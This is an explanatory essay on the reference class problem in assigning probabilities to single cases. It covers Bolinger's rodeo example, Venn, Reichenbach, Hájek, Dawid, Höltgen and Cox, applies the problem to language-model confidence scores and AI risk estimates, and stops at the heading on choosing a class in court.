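# The reference class problem in judging AI confidence and AI risk estimates

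## What is the reference class problem?

The reference class problem is a difficulty in assigning a probability to a single case. The usual method is to count how often similar cases turned out a certain way. The group of cases counted is the *reference class*. But any case resembles others in many respects, and the frequency usually changes with the respect one chooses. For example, a passenger who wants to know the chance that tonight's flight will crash could count crashes among all flights, among flights by this make of aircraft, or among this airline's flights over the last ten years, and would get a different answer from each.

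The reference class problem arises when insurers price life insurance, when doctors tell patients their odds, and when courts weigh statistical evidence against a defendant.

### From a group to a single case

The reasoning at issue has a simple form, which logicians call direct inference or the statistical syllogism:

- A share *p* of the Fs are G.
- This case is an F.
- So the probability that this case is G is *p*.

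Here F is the reference class and G is the outcome. If eight in ten 50-year-old men live another ten years, and Smith is a 50-year-old man, then the probability that he does is 0.8.

If the premises of an ordinary deduction such as "all Fs are G, this case is an F, so this case is G" are true, no other set of true premises can lead to the opposite conclusion. This guarantee fails when the first premise gives a proportion instead of "all". Smith may also be a coal miner, and perhaps only five in ten coal miners live another ten years. The same form of inference then gives him a 0.5 probability of living another ten years, as well as the earlier 0.8, even though the premises are true in both cases.

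In symbols, the problem arises for a case *a* when *a* belongs to two classes S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and Pr(G | S₁) ≠ Pr(G | S₂), where Pr(G | S₁) is the probability of G among members of S₁. More data on the same two classes will not help, because counting a million fifty-year-old men and a million miners would make the two figures more exact without bringing them closer together.

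### Alfred at the rodeo

A small example shows how much the answers can differ. In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo that some people had entered without paying, and asked whether a court may hold one of the spectators liable on statistics alone. *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (Bolinger, 2018) gives a version in which the organizers sell 25 tickets but 500 people turn up in the stands. Since 475 of them did not pay, the probability that Alfred, one of the 500, did not pay seems to be 0.95. This inference looks safe only because the story mentions just one group that Alfred belongs to.

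So Bolinger adds some detail. Now 1,000 people attend, and only ten of them paid. Ten of the attendees are former boy scouts, of whom nine paid. Three are Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout. The share of cases in a reference class in which the outcome occurred is the *base rate* of that outcome, and Alfred's three classes have very different base rates of non-payment:

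| Reference class | Members | Did not pay | Base rate of non-payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 1,000 | 990 | 0.99 |
| Former boy scouts | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Canadians | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

Every row of the table is correct, but the first implies that Alfred almost certainly cheated, and the second that he very probably paid.

We can't always solve the problem by using everything we know about Alfred at once. Suppose he is the only Canadian former boy scout. Then that class has one member, and all we could learn from it is whether Alfred paid, which is what we wanted to find out. The same thing happens with real people. If the members of a class must match the individual in every respect, the class shrinks to that individual. We can require a match in only some respects, but there are many ways to choose them, and each produces a class with its own base rate.

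(There is a wrinkle in the numbers. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian. If Alfred is the only person who is both, he paid. This is an accident of the figures. Let eleven people pay instead of ten and the giveaway disappears, while the base rate among attendees still rounds to 0.99.)

According to Bolinger, choosing a row requires some reason to regard one class as uniquely relevant to the outcome, and such reasons usually appeal to causes or to how natural the class is. A doctor examining a biopsy considers the size and shape of the growth and ignores the day of the week it was found. That seems right, but the doctor's reason comes from knowing how tumors behave, not from the counts. We have no comparable knowledge about Alfred. Perhaps scouting makes people honest, or perhaps the scouts came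 as a group and someone bought their tickets in advance, but we can't tell from the table.

The choice can matter a good deal outside philosophers' rodeos. Bolinger discusses an episode from the life of the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman called him over, gave him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. All the other black men in the club were attendants, so within that class the base rate was close to one. But the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin wore a suit, and among men in suits the rate would have been close to zero. (Bolinger's main complaint against the woman is a different one: even a high probability would not have entitled her to treat the question as closed, given the wrong she risked doing him.)

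### Venn and Reichenbach

John Venn set out the problem at length in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He held that probability concerns long series of cases that show regularities as a whole, even though the individual cases are irregular. An insurer or a doctor, however, starts with one person, say John Smith, and has to find the series to which he belongs. Venn argued that there is no such single series, because every individual has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes observable in it" and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes.

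Venn illustrates the problem with imaginary survival rates that could apply to a thirty-year-old man who is a pauper and has tuberculosis. In his example, 99 in 100 men aged thirty survive the year, compared with 19 in 20 paupers of that age and one in three men with tuberculosis.

Venn thought that this perplexity came in a mild form and an aggravated one. It is mild when the classes sit inside one another, as Suffolk farmers sit inside Englishmen and Englishmen inside men. We can then move toward the narrower class until there are too few records to use. It is aggravated when the classes merely overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine Englishmen in ten but benefits nine consumptives in ten, and that John Smith is a consumptive Englishman. These statistics can't tell him whether to go, because both could be true whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen died in Madeira or nearly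 all recovered. Venn admitted that in practice we would go by the state of Smith's lungs and not by his place of birth. But he added that this brings in knowledge from outside the data, which by themselves leave us in "absolute perplexity".

This did not trouble Venn. An insurance office could charge Smith the rate for Englishmen or the rate for consumptives, and its books would balance in the long run either way. That would hold only until the consumptives saw the tables and all asked for the cheaper rate, which would change the mix of customers on which the office had based its rates. The two rates contradict each other only if we take them to describe Smith himself, and Venn held that we can conclude "nothing whatever" about Smith in particular.

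That position is consistent, but it doesn't help Smith decide whether to go. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its name, proposed a way to choose a class. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), he wrote that to find the probability of an individual future event, we must first put the event into "a suitable reference class", and that different classes will yield different probabilities. His rule was, roughly, to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

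### Is there a true number, and which class should one use?

Venn and Reichenbach were partly answering different questions, and it pays to keep them apart.

The metaphysical question is whether the case at hand has one true probability. Philosophers and statisticians call this an *individual probability*, meaning one that belongs to a particular case rather than to a group. It isn't obvious that Alfred has one, because he either paid or didn't, and a camera at the gate would have settled it. One response is that probabilities are always relative to a class. On that view, 0.99 given that Alfred attended and 0.10 given that he was a scout are different quantities, so they don't conflict, just as the distance from London to Paris doesn't conflict with the distance from London to Rome.

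The epistemic question of which class we should use remains however we answer the metaphysical one. Someone who holds that all probabilities are relative to a class still needs some number to decide whether to fine Alfred. Someone who believes in true individual probabilities is hardly better off, because nobody can observe them. Alfred's case gives us only one outcome, which is consistent with any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

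Treating probabilities as beliefs instead of frequencies does not remove the reference class problem. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks $30 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 0.3 in rain. Jonathan Fuller has proposed, for evidence-based medicine, that a probability for one patient is just the doctor's credence about that patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misidentifies the difficulty, because the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should determine the credence. The doctor still has the same studies to work from, covering the same overlapping groups of patients.

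### Checking probabilities against outcomes

Forecasters judge a person or system over many probability estimates, because one outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. They mainly use two measures.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on 200 days is calibrated at that level if it rains on about 140 of them. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not.

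Calibration alone can't tell us which class to use for Alfred. Suppose three forecasters each assign a probability of non-payment to every one of the 1,000 people at Bolinger's rodeo. Ann gives everybody 0.99. Ben gives the former scouts 0.10 and everybody else the base rate among non-scouts, which is 989/990, or about 0.999. Carla also uses base rates, giving the Canadians 0.33 and everybody else about 0.992. All three are perfectly calibrated, because among the people a forecaster gives a particular probability, the share of non-payers is exactly that probability (before rounding). Yet Alfred gets 0.99 from Ann, 0.10 from Ben and 0.33 from Carla.

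So calibration alone does not settle the disagreement. The forecasters' Brier scores do differ, and Ben's is the best at 0.0019, compared with 0.0086 for Carla and 0.0099 for Ann. This is a good reason to prefer his forecasts for the crowd as a whole, but a weaker reason to accept his number for Alfred. Ben's lead comes from the nine scouts who paid, and we still have to decide whether their record applies to a scout who is also Canadian.

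### Two numbers about AI

Suppose someone asks a language model in what year two countries signed a minor treaty, and the model gives a year and adds "90% confident". This number is a *confidence score*, meant as the probability that the answer is right. To check it, we could count how often the model is right among all the answers to which it attaches 90%, among its answers to history questions, or among its answers about obscure treaties. It could easily be right nine times in ten over the first class and six times in ten over the last. Anyone with an answer key can calculate these rates, and there are thousands of answers to count, but it is unclear whether any of the rates, or some combination of them, is the correct probability for this answer.

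Suppose an expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 10%. No such catastrophe has happened, and nobody has a sample of civilizations that built advanced AI in which to count how many suffered one. The expert can widen the class, for example to dangerous technologies in general, but there are many ways to widen it and no correct answers against which to compare them. Or the expert can offer the 10% as a bare credence, in which case we may ask why it is 10% and not 1% or 50%. Waiting for the outcome would not tell us much either. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecast. If it never happens, the 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a rival forecast of 1% gets 0.0001, but a difference on a single event that both forecasters thought unlikely is little evidence of which forecast was better.

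## Does every account of probability face the problem?

The examples so far get their probabilities by counting, so it is natural to blame frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Philosophers have often done so, and have treated the reference class problem as a fatal objection to frequentism that leaves its rivals alone. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the rivals face it too. His argument runs roughly as follows:

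- Some versions of each account of probability put real constraints on the number a case may get. On these versions the number depends on how we classify the case, and we can classify it in several ways.
- Other versions put almost no constraint on the number. They avoid the problem, but they leave it obscure why anyone should rely on their probabilities in forming beliefs or making decisions.
- So an account of probability either faces the reference class problem or fails to explain why probability should guide us.

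Hájek calls unconstrained accounts of probability "no-theory" theories. He examines the known accounts one at a time and has no general proof that an informative account must depend on classification, so his argument relies on the survey being complete and accurate.

### Frequencies

Actual frequentism defines the probability of an attribute in a finite class as the share of the class's actual members that have it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek applies this definition to his own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and these classes presumably have different survival rates. He also belongs to a class whose other members are the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle in Santa Monica and Mount Everest. Two of the four are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that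 Hájek has a probability of 1/2 of being under seven feet. Actual frequentism by itself gives no reason to discard that class and keep the non-smokers.

Hypothetical frequentism replaces the actual share with the share we would approach if the class were infinite. This helps with a coin tossed only once, whose probability of heads must be 0 or 1 under actual frequentism. But in an infinite class the share also depends on the order in which we count, so a hypothetical frequentist has to choose a sequence as well as a class. For example, half the whole numbers are even if we take them in the usual order. If we list the same numbers as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, the share of even numbers approaches a quarter.

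### Symmetry and logic

The classical account, which goes back to Laplace, needs no record of past events. We divide the possibilities into equally likely cases and take the share in which the outcome occurs. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. What is the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot? If we treat all lengths as equally likely, it is 1/2. But a cube has a side of at most half a foot exactly when its face has an area of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if we treat all areas as equally likely, the probability is 1/4. By volume, it is 1/8. The answer depends on whether we choose length, area or volume, just as the answer for Alfred at the rodeo depended on whether we chose scouts or Canadians.

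A defender can point out that many cases have only one natural description. If a prize is behind one of three doors, nobody seriously proposes a probability other than 1/3 for each door. That seems right, but a frequentist also avoids the reference class problem when there is only one natural class.

The logical account looks better placed, because it builds the evidence into the probability. Rudolf Carnap defined the degree to which evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* as

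c(h, e) = m(h & e) / m(e),

where m is an initial weighting of all the complete descriptions of the world. However, we still need m, and Carnap ended up with a whole family of candidates. Suppose we have examined *s* individuals, of which *s*ⱼ were of type *j*, and there are *k* types in all. The support for the next one being of type *j* is then

(sⱼ + λ/k) / (s + λ),

where λ can be any positive number, and a higher λ means slower learning. Say we draw ten marbles from a bag that may hold four colors, and eight are red. With λ = 4, the probability that the next marble is red is 9/14, or about 0.64. With λ = 40 it is 18/50, or 0.36. It's hard to see how logic could tell us which λ to use.

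We also need to specify the evidence, *e*. Carnap said to use our total evidence. *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (Hájek, 2023) compares this with the choice of a reference class. Intuitively, the right class captures all the evidence relevant to the outcome, but we can't tell which evidence is relevant without already having some probabilities.

One way to avoid the problem is to give no formula, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson does. He starts from an initial probability that measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation, and he resists demands to define it operationally, so he can't be criticized for picking the wrong λ. But two people who disagree about Alfred can each claim that the initial plausibilities support their view, and by Hájek's standard that is the drawback of avoiding the problem this way.

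### Propensities and credences

On the propensity account, a probability is a physical tendency, such as a coin's tendency to land heads. Some versions attach the tendency to a repeatable set of conditions. We then have to say which conditions count: tosses of this coin, tosses of this coin by this person, or tosses of this coin by this person starting heads up. Other versions attach the tendency to this very toss, much as a particular lump of arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever eats it. This removes the choice of conditions, but the statistician Philip Dawid complains in *On Individual Risk* (2014) that it leaves little guidance on how to assess the tendency, except by going back to frequencies.

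That leaves credences, which orthodox subjectivists require only to obey the probability calculus and to change in the standard way when evidence comes in. They argue that if my credences break these rules and I bet accordingly, someone can sell me a set of bets on which I lose whatever happens. But very strange credences can obey the rules. The Stanford entry's example is a person who is 99.9% sure that a certain sentence rules the universe. Avoiding a certain loss gives me a reason to make my credences fit together, but it doesn't give a consumptive Englishman a reason to rely on them when deciding whether to go to Madeira.

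So most subjectivists want more. Frank Ramsey asked what credence it would be best to have that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, for someone who habitually goes by the color. He answered that it should in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This is sensible advice, and it has a reference class in it. Why yellow toadstools, and not yellow toadstools that grow under birches? A more formal rule tells us to adopt the relative frequency of an event as our credence once we learn it:

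P(A | relfreq(A) = x) = x.

The entry adds that this means the frequency "in some suitable reference class", which is where we came in.

I think Hájek's label is a little harsh on orthodox subjectivists, who do have a theory of how credences should cohere and change.

 

But any of Alfred's three numbers can belong to a set of probabilities that fit together. Bayesians also use other tools to move from groups to individuals, chiefly prior probabilities and judgements that certain cases are interchangeable, and using these tools involves deciding which cases to treat alike.

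### Hájek's proposal

Hájek thinks that we can dissolve the metaphysical question, whether the case has one true probability, but not the epistemic question of which number to use. Textbooks start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B from them:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Hájek treats conditional probability as more basic than unconditional probability. On this view, a probability always belongs to a case under a description, even when we don't mention the description. So there is no single probability that John Smith will live to 61. There is one probability given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50, and another given only that he is an Englishman aged 50. Smith still has to choose which one to act on.

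Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that a description does not determine a single probability, because different mortality tables can give different rates for consumptive Englishmen aged 50.

The objection doesn't apply to the rodeo case. We know how many former scouts attended and how many of them paid, so "former scout" gives a single probability, 0.10. Smith's case is different because his next eleven years haven't happened yet, and any table describes other people. Hájek could reply that two tables cover different populations, say hospital patients and parishioners, and that a fuller description would separate them. But then we need to know which population Smith resembles, which is the original problem. Or he could reply that both tables estimate a single correct conditional probability. He would then have to explain what makes it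 correct, and his own dilemma applies to that explanation.

Machine learning makes the problem worse, because a description of a person is necessary to get a probability but often not enough to determine it. Two models can use the same description of each person, learn from the same data and achieve the same average accuracy, yet give the same person different probabilities. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*.

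### From groups to individuals, and back

Dawid distinguishes two ways of connecting individual risks with group frequencies. The familiar way starts with the group. Suppose we want the risk that a student, Karl, will fail his statistics exam. He fails one in ten of his other exams, and four in ten of the other students fail statistics. Either 0.1 or 0.4 could be taken as his risk. We would like to combine the two figures to account for both Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty. Dawid notes that this is possible in principle, but the mathematics is advanced and hard to apply.

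Even a long-run frequency from a class that contains only Karl's own attempts at the statistics exam need not equal his risk of failing the first time he sits it. Suppose he could take the exam over and over, and each failure dented his confidence while each pass restored it. Dawid models this with an urn that holds one red ball, for a pass, and one green ball, for a failure. We draw a ball, put it back with another of the same color, and repeat. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2, but the share of red draws in the long run is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

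Dawid's alternative starts with the individual. A forecaster gives each case a probability, by whatever means, and we check the probabilities against groups of outcomes. The checks get harder:

- Over all the cases, the average forecast should match the share of events that happen.
- The two should also match among the cases that received the same forecast.
- They should match on subsets that we pick without looking at the outcomes or the forecaster's information, such as every second day.
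- They should match on any subset that we can pick using the information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain.

If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always announces 50% passes the first two checks and fails the third.

If two forecasters use only the same information and both pass the last check on every such subset, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero as the sequence of cases continues indefinitely. Group frequencies then determine the individual forecasts without anyone having to choose a reference class first.

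However, the forecasts agree only in the limit, so we could change Karl's number, or those of a million students, and still pass. No method is guaranteed to pass in every possible future. The forecasts also depend on the forecaster's information, so someone who knows both the wind speed and whether it rained should give different probabilities from someone who knows only whether it rained.

The rodeo illustrates the first catch. Ann, Ben and Carla each matched the outcomes among the people to whom they gave the same probability. But suppose they all know who was a scout and who is Canadian, and that Alfred is the only person who is both. Ann's forecasts for the scouts average 0.99 and Carla's average 0.93, while the true share of non-payers among them is 0.10. Ben's forecasts for the three Canadians average 0.70, and the true share is 0.33. So all three fail the last check. To pass it, a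 forecaster would have to give Alfred a 0 or 1 that matches his outcome, because one of the subsets contains only him. Höltgen makes the general complaint that Dawid's condition can amount to demanding calibration on individual data points. Dawid avoids this demand by using infinite sequences, but in an infinite sequence the forecast for Alfred can be anything.

For a prisoner who is up for parole, Dawid would consider everything he knows about the man and people like him, and settle on the odds at which he would bet. Others could check his record over many such forecasts. He refuses to be judged on how close he comes to the objective individual risks, since "there are no such things!" He also allows that a forecaster may deliberately use only a few characteristics, because forecasts that use a lot of detail are harder to get right. A legislature could even fix the list of characteristics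 in law, which would be choosing a reference class openly and for practical reasons.

### Probabilities as the output of a method

Höltgen goes further and argues that every probability is the output of a *prediction method*, which has two parts. We first form an abstraction *x* of the situation, keeping some features and ignoring the rest. We then apply a predictor p, a function that turns the abstraction and an event A into a number p(x, A).

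On Höltgen's account, every probability depends on a model, even in the cases that look most objective. When we give each face of a twenty-sided die a probability of 1/20, we consider its symmetry and ignore how the croupier throws it. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used more information about roulette wheels and predicted the results better than the standard odds allow. The actress Angelina Jolie reported that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably by treating her as a woman with a particular mutation and looking up the rate. Dawid asks whether she was right to regard the figure as her own risk. Höltgen says she was, provided we remember that the risk depends on a model.

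If we construct probabilities, we need some reason to construct them one way and not another. Höltgen's reason is calibration on a finite set of cases. Predictions p₁, …, p_d are calibrated for outcomes y₁, …, y_d, each coded 0 or 1, if

p₁ + … + p_d = y₁ + … + y_d.

In words, the predictions for a set of cases add up to the number of events that happen in that set. Höltgen proves that we can correctly predict the total benefit of a policy if this holds on each set of cases whose outcomes matter equally to us, so we needn't demand it of every set.

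His example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If getting wet is a loss of 3 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1, I should take it when the probability of rain is above 0.25. To know how well this policy will serve me, I need the forecast probabilities to add up to the number of rainy days, both over the days above 0.25 and over the days below it. They don't also have to do so for other groups of days, such as Tuesdays.

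Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, and we choose one that we expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about.

We can try this out on the rodeo. Suppose the organizers fine everyone whose probability of non-payment is above 0.5:

| Forecaster | People fined | Wrongly fined | Non-payers let off |
|---|---|---|---|
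| Ann | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Carla | 997 | 8 | 1 |
| Ben | 990 | 1 | 1 |

Each forecaster's probabilities correctly predict the numbers of mistakes in that forecaster's row. If the organizers mind both kinds of mistake equally, they should use Ben's method, which makes two mistakes, while Carla's makes nine and Ann's makes ten. They can decide this without asking which class Alfred really belongs to. So Höltgen seems to be right in the organizers' case, at least if the next crowd resembles this one.

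### A single decision

Alfred faces only one fine, so it doesn't help him that the errors cancel out over a thousand people. Jolie likewise had one decision to make about surgery. Höltgen grants that when we make only a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, calibration on so small a set is too much to hope for. A set with one member is calibrated only if the prediction is 0 or 1.

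One of his suggestions is that we evaluate policies rather than single actions, since we often judge a decision by the rule behind it. This helps a hospital, which will apply its rule again, more than it helps a patient. The patient wants to know which rule to apply in a single case, and the rules may conflict.

Höltgen also argues that a method's good record gives us some reason to trust its next prediction. He supports this with a bound on how often a sample can mislead us. If we draw *d* predictions from a larger population, the share of possible samples whose average error exceeds the population's by ε or more is at most exp(−dε²/2). The same bound holds for samples whose average error is lower than the population's by ε or more. Suppose a method's average error over the whole population is 0.2. With 500 predictions, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples would show an average error below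 0.05, so a good record over 500 cases is evidence about the method. But for *d* = 1 and the same gap of 0.15, the bound is about 99%, which is too weak to be useful. Höltgen accepts that the reason to trust a single prediction may be small, but maintains that there is some.

The bound assumes that the new case comes from the same population as the record, but we can regard Alfred as a draw from the spectators, the scouts or the Canadians. Since Ann, Ben and Carla are all calibrated, their records give us some reason to believe each of his three numbers, which doesn't help us choose among them. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for one individual.

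Höltgen also suggests being more cautious when the stakes are high and the cases are few, and using a range of probabilities to represent disagreement between methods. Alfred's range would run from 0.10 to 0.99. Ranges are calibrated, in Höltgen's weaker sense, if the number of events that occur falls between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. He points out that a forecaster who gives a range of 0 to 1 for every case will always meet this standard.

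## How have frequentists tried to choose the right class?

Frequentists have proposed several rules for choosing a reference class, and critics have found a case that breaks each one.

### The narrowest class

Reichenbach's rule is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* splits this rule into two steps. First, we provisionally accept the conclusion of a statistical syllogism. Then we withdraw it if we learn that the case also belongs to a subset where the trait is more or less common. Suppose 5% of dogs have fleas. The probability that Flint, a dachshund, has fleas is 0.05 until we learn that 10% of dachshunds do.

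The rule gives no answer when classes merely overlap. In Thorn's example, dachshunds are both small-breed dogs and boarhounds. Suppose 60% of small-breed dogs and 40% of boarhounds live at least twelve years, and we have no figures for dachshunds. Neither class contains the other, so there is no narrowest one. Reichenbach accepted this and advised against forming any judgement in such cases.

Even when there is a narrowest class, it may be useless. The narrowest class containing Flint is {Flint}, and the share of its members that reach the age of twelve is either 0 or 1. Reichenbach could reply that we have no reliable statistics for that class. But the philosopher Henry Kyburg noticed that we can build narrow classes with very reliable statistics. One such class contains Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds. We know without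 examining any dogs that almost none of its members reach twelve, but we learn nothing about Flint from this.

In 1971 Wesley Salmon proposed that we use the broadest *homogeneous* class instead. A class is homogeneous for an outcome if no further division of it changes the outcome's frequency. This explains why we needn't split dachshunds by the day of the week they were born, because the rates would presumably stay the same.

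But if a class is finite and its members have different outcomes, there is always some way to divide it into subclasses with different rates. Nine of the ten former scouts at Bolinger's rodeo paid. If we divide the ten by seat number, one seat has a non-payment rate of 1 and the other nine have a rate of 0. Taken literally, then, a finite class is homogeneous only if all its members have the same outcome, so every probability is 0 or 1. Salmon avoided this by treating a reference class as an infinite sequence of events ordered in time and restricting how we may divide the sequence. As Thorn points out, there is no obvious way to extend this to a population with no order in time, such as dogs or spectators.

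### When does a subset win?

Kyburg dealt with one-member classes by working with ranges. Suppose 25% of Californians have a university degree, and all we know about southern Californians is that their rate is between 10% and 40%. Under Kyburg's rule, a subset's statistics override the larger class's only if the larger class's range does not fit inside the subset's. Since 25% lies between 10% and 40%, we keep 25% for a southern Californian. If the subset's range had been 30% to 40%, we would have used that instead. The class {Flint} never overrides a larger class, because its range is 0% to 100% and every other range fits inside that.

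When two overlapping classes give conflicting figures, a natural extension is to use the whole range between them, which is 0.4 to 0.6 for Flint's chance of reaching twelve. Thorn finds this reasonable. But the range spans only the two figures we happen to have, and both would still be true if every dachshund lived to twelve, or if none did.

John Pollock used a different kind of premise, probabilities that follow from laws of nature, and preferred the inference from a subset whenever it would contradict the inference from the larger class. Thorn argues that both Kyburg's and Pollock's rules fail in a case where 51% of all the balls in urns made by the ACME company are red. If all we know about a ball is that it is in one of these urns, which holds a hundred balls, its probability of being red is 0.51. We then inspect the urn in a light that shows only which balls are white, and we count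 49. At most 51 of the hundred can be red, so the proportion of red balls in the urn is between 0 and 0.51. Because that range includes 0.51, Kyburg's rule keeps the company-wide figure. Pollock's rule gives the same answer. But 0.51 is correct for this urn only if every ball that isn't white is red, and we have no reason to believe that.

Thorn's remedy is to compare what we know about the subset with what we would know about an arbitrary subset of the same size. We could not rule out 60 reds among an arbitrary hundred ACME balls. We can rule them out in this urn, so we may no longer treat its contents as a typical hundred, and the inference to 0.51 fails. (Thorn's test removes 0.51 without supplying a replacement.)

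Another of Thorn's cases, adapted from Pollock, concerns Herman, a sea tortoise. Suppose we have no idea how many sea tortoises can fly, but we know that at least 90% of birds can and that there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises. It follows that at least 9/11 of birds and sea tortoises combined can fly. Herman belongs to this combined class, and the range for sea tortoises alone is an uninformative 0 to 1, so we would conclude that Herman can probably fly. Kyburg and Pollock both excluded the combined class as not *projectable*, or roughly, unfit to generalize from. Neither gave a test for which classes are projectable, and Thorn complains that they used the notion ad hoc. Thorn's own test blocks the inference because we know much more about the birds than we would about what remained of the combined class after removing an arbitrary group as numerous as the sea tortoises.

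These repairs help us to discard bad classes. They don't help much with Alfred, whose two narrower classes are both perfectly respectable.

### Two instruments

Statisticians have faced the same problem in their own work. When they report that a method errs 5% of the time, the 5% is a frequency in a class of results that the experiment might have produced, and they have to decide which possible results belong in that class.

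*Cox's (1958) weighing machine example* (2017) illustrates the difficulty with someone who weighs herself on two scales, using each half the time. One scale is always right and the other is right with probability 0.5, so her reports overall are right with probability 0.75. But if we know that she used the bad scale today, it would be odd to quote 0.75 for today's report.

*Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference* (Cox, 1958) gives the original example, which is more interesting because the wrong class looks better by the usual standards. We want to test whether some quantity is zero or positive, and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. A coin toss decides whether we measure it with an imprecise instrument, whose errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ₁, or a much more precise one with standard deviation σ₂. We know which instrument we got. The natural test is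 to announce a positive result if the reading exceeds 1.64 standard deviations of the instrument we used, which gives a 5% false-alarm rate on each.

But we can detect more true effects of about the size of σ₁ if we report an effect when the reading is above 1.28σ₁ on the imprecise instrument or above 5σ₂ on the precise one. The false-alarm rate is then about 10% on the imprecise instrument and almost zero on the precise one, so it still averages 5%. Cox thought this test might suit someone who wanted a rule with good long-run properties. But he wrote that it is "surely no good" for someone who wants to know what can be learned from the data in hand. If we know our reading came from the imprecise instrument, the precise readings we might have taken seem irrelevant.

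The statistician R. A. Fisher called a group like the imprecise readings a *recognizable subset*, meaning that we can tell our case belongs to it and that its error rate differs from the overall rate. He proposed that a probability applies to a single case only if the case belongs to no such subset. In 1956 he thought this finally justified his way of turning probabilities about data into probabilities about unknown quantities. Zabell writes in *R. A. Fisher and Fiducial Argument* (1992) that the crucial argument rested on Fisher's intuition that a standard interval for an average contained no recognizable subset. Buehler and Feddersen found one in 1963.

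Cox advised counting only results that resemble ours in every respect that carries no information about the unknown quantity. This works well in his example, since the coin toss has nothing to do with the quantity we are measuring. Narrowing the class also has no drawback there, because we already know how precise each instrument is. Usually, though, we have to estimate the rate in a narrower class from the cases in it, and having fewer cases makes the estimate less precise.

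### Four questions about Byzantine coins

Suppose a language model answers 200 history questions and gets 180 right. Four of the questions are about Byzantine coins, and it gets one of those right. How likely is it to answer the next question about Byzantine coins correctly?

The standard error of a rate *p* estimated from *n* cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample to another:

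| Reference class | Right | Rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History questions | 180 of 200 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Byzantine coins | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The first rate is precise, but it is based mostly on other kinds of question. The second is based on the right kind, but one more correct answer would have doubled it.

Reichenbach would presumably not have counted four answers as reliable statistics, so his rule gives 0.90. Kyburg's rule gives something quite different. If we use 95% confidence intervals as the ranges, history runs from 0.85 to 0.94 and coins from 0.01 to 0.81. The history range does not fit inside the coin range, so the coins win, and all we may conclude is that the probability lies between 0.01 and 0.81. (Bayesians would usually settle on a number between 0.25 and 0.90.)

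Liu and Meng (2015), in *There is Individualized Treatment. Why Not Individualized Inference?*, call this the trade-off between relevance and robustness. They imagine a doctor choosing a treatment for a Mr. Payne, who is 50 years old, weighs 200 pounds and exercises once a month. The doctor has results from a clinical trial. If she averages over everyone in the trial, she includes a 12-year-old girl. If she insists on patients who match Mr. Payne exactly, she may have none. Suppose she already matches on some characteristics, such as age, and is considering one more, such as blood pressure. Liu and Meng show that the average improvement in her squared prediction error is

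(gain in relevance) − (loss in robustness).

The gain is the average squared difference between the true mean responses of the broader and narrower groups. The loss is the extra squared error from estimating the narrower group's mean from fewer patients.

We can apply this to the coins. Let *r* be the model's true rate on questions about Byzantine coins, and treat the 0.90 for history as exact. Using the history rate for a coin question gives a squared error of (0.90 − r)². Using the rate from four coin questions gives an average squared error of r(1 − r)/4. So the narrower class is better, on average, if

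(0.90 − r)² > r(1 − r)/4,

which holds when *r* is below about 0.66. (It also holds above 0.98, where the model would nearly always get all four right.) If the true rate is 0.8, we do better to ignore the coin record altogether, even though it is the record of exactly the kind of question we are asking about. Unfortunately, *r* is the number we are trying to find.

Liu and Meng extend the comparison from patients to statistical methods. A statistician judges a method by trying it on imaginary datasets, and has to decide how closely these should match the real one. Ordinary frequentist methods use datasets that needn't match it at all, while Bayesian methods require a match on all the data. Liu and Meng would rather match on some features and choose which ones for each problem, much as Cox did with the instruments. They call the right amount of matching "the Holy Grail of statistical inference"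 and have no general formula for it.

### Choosing a class in court

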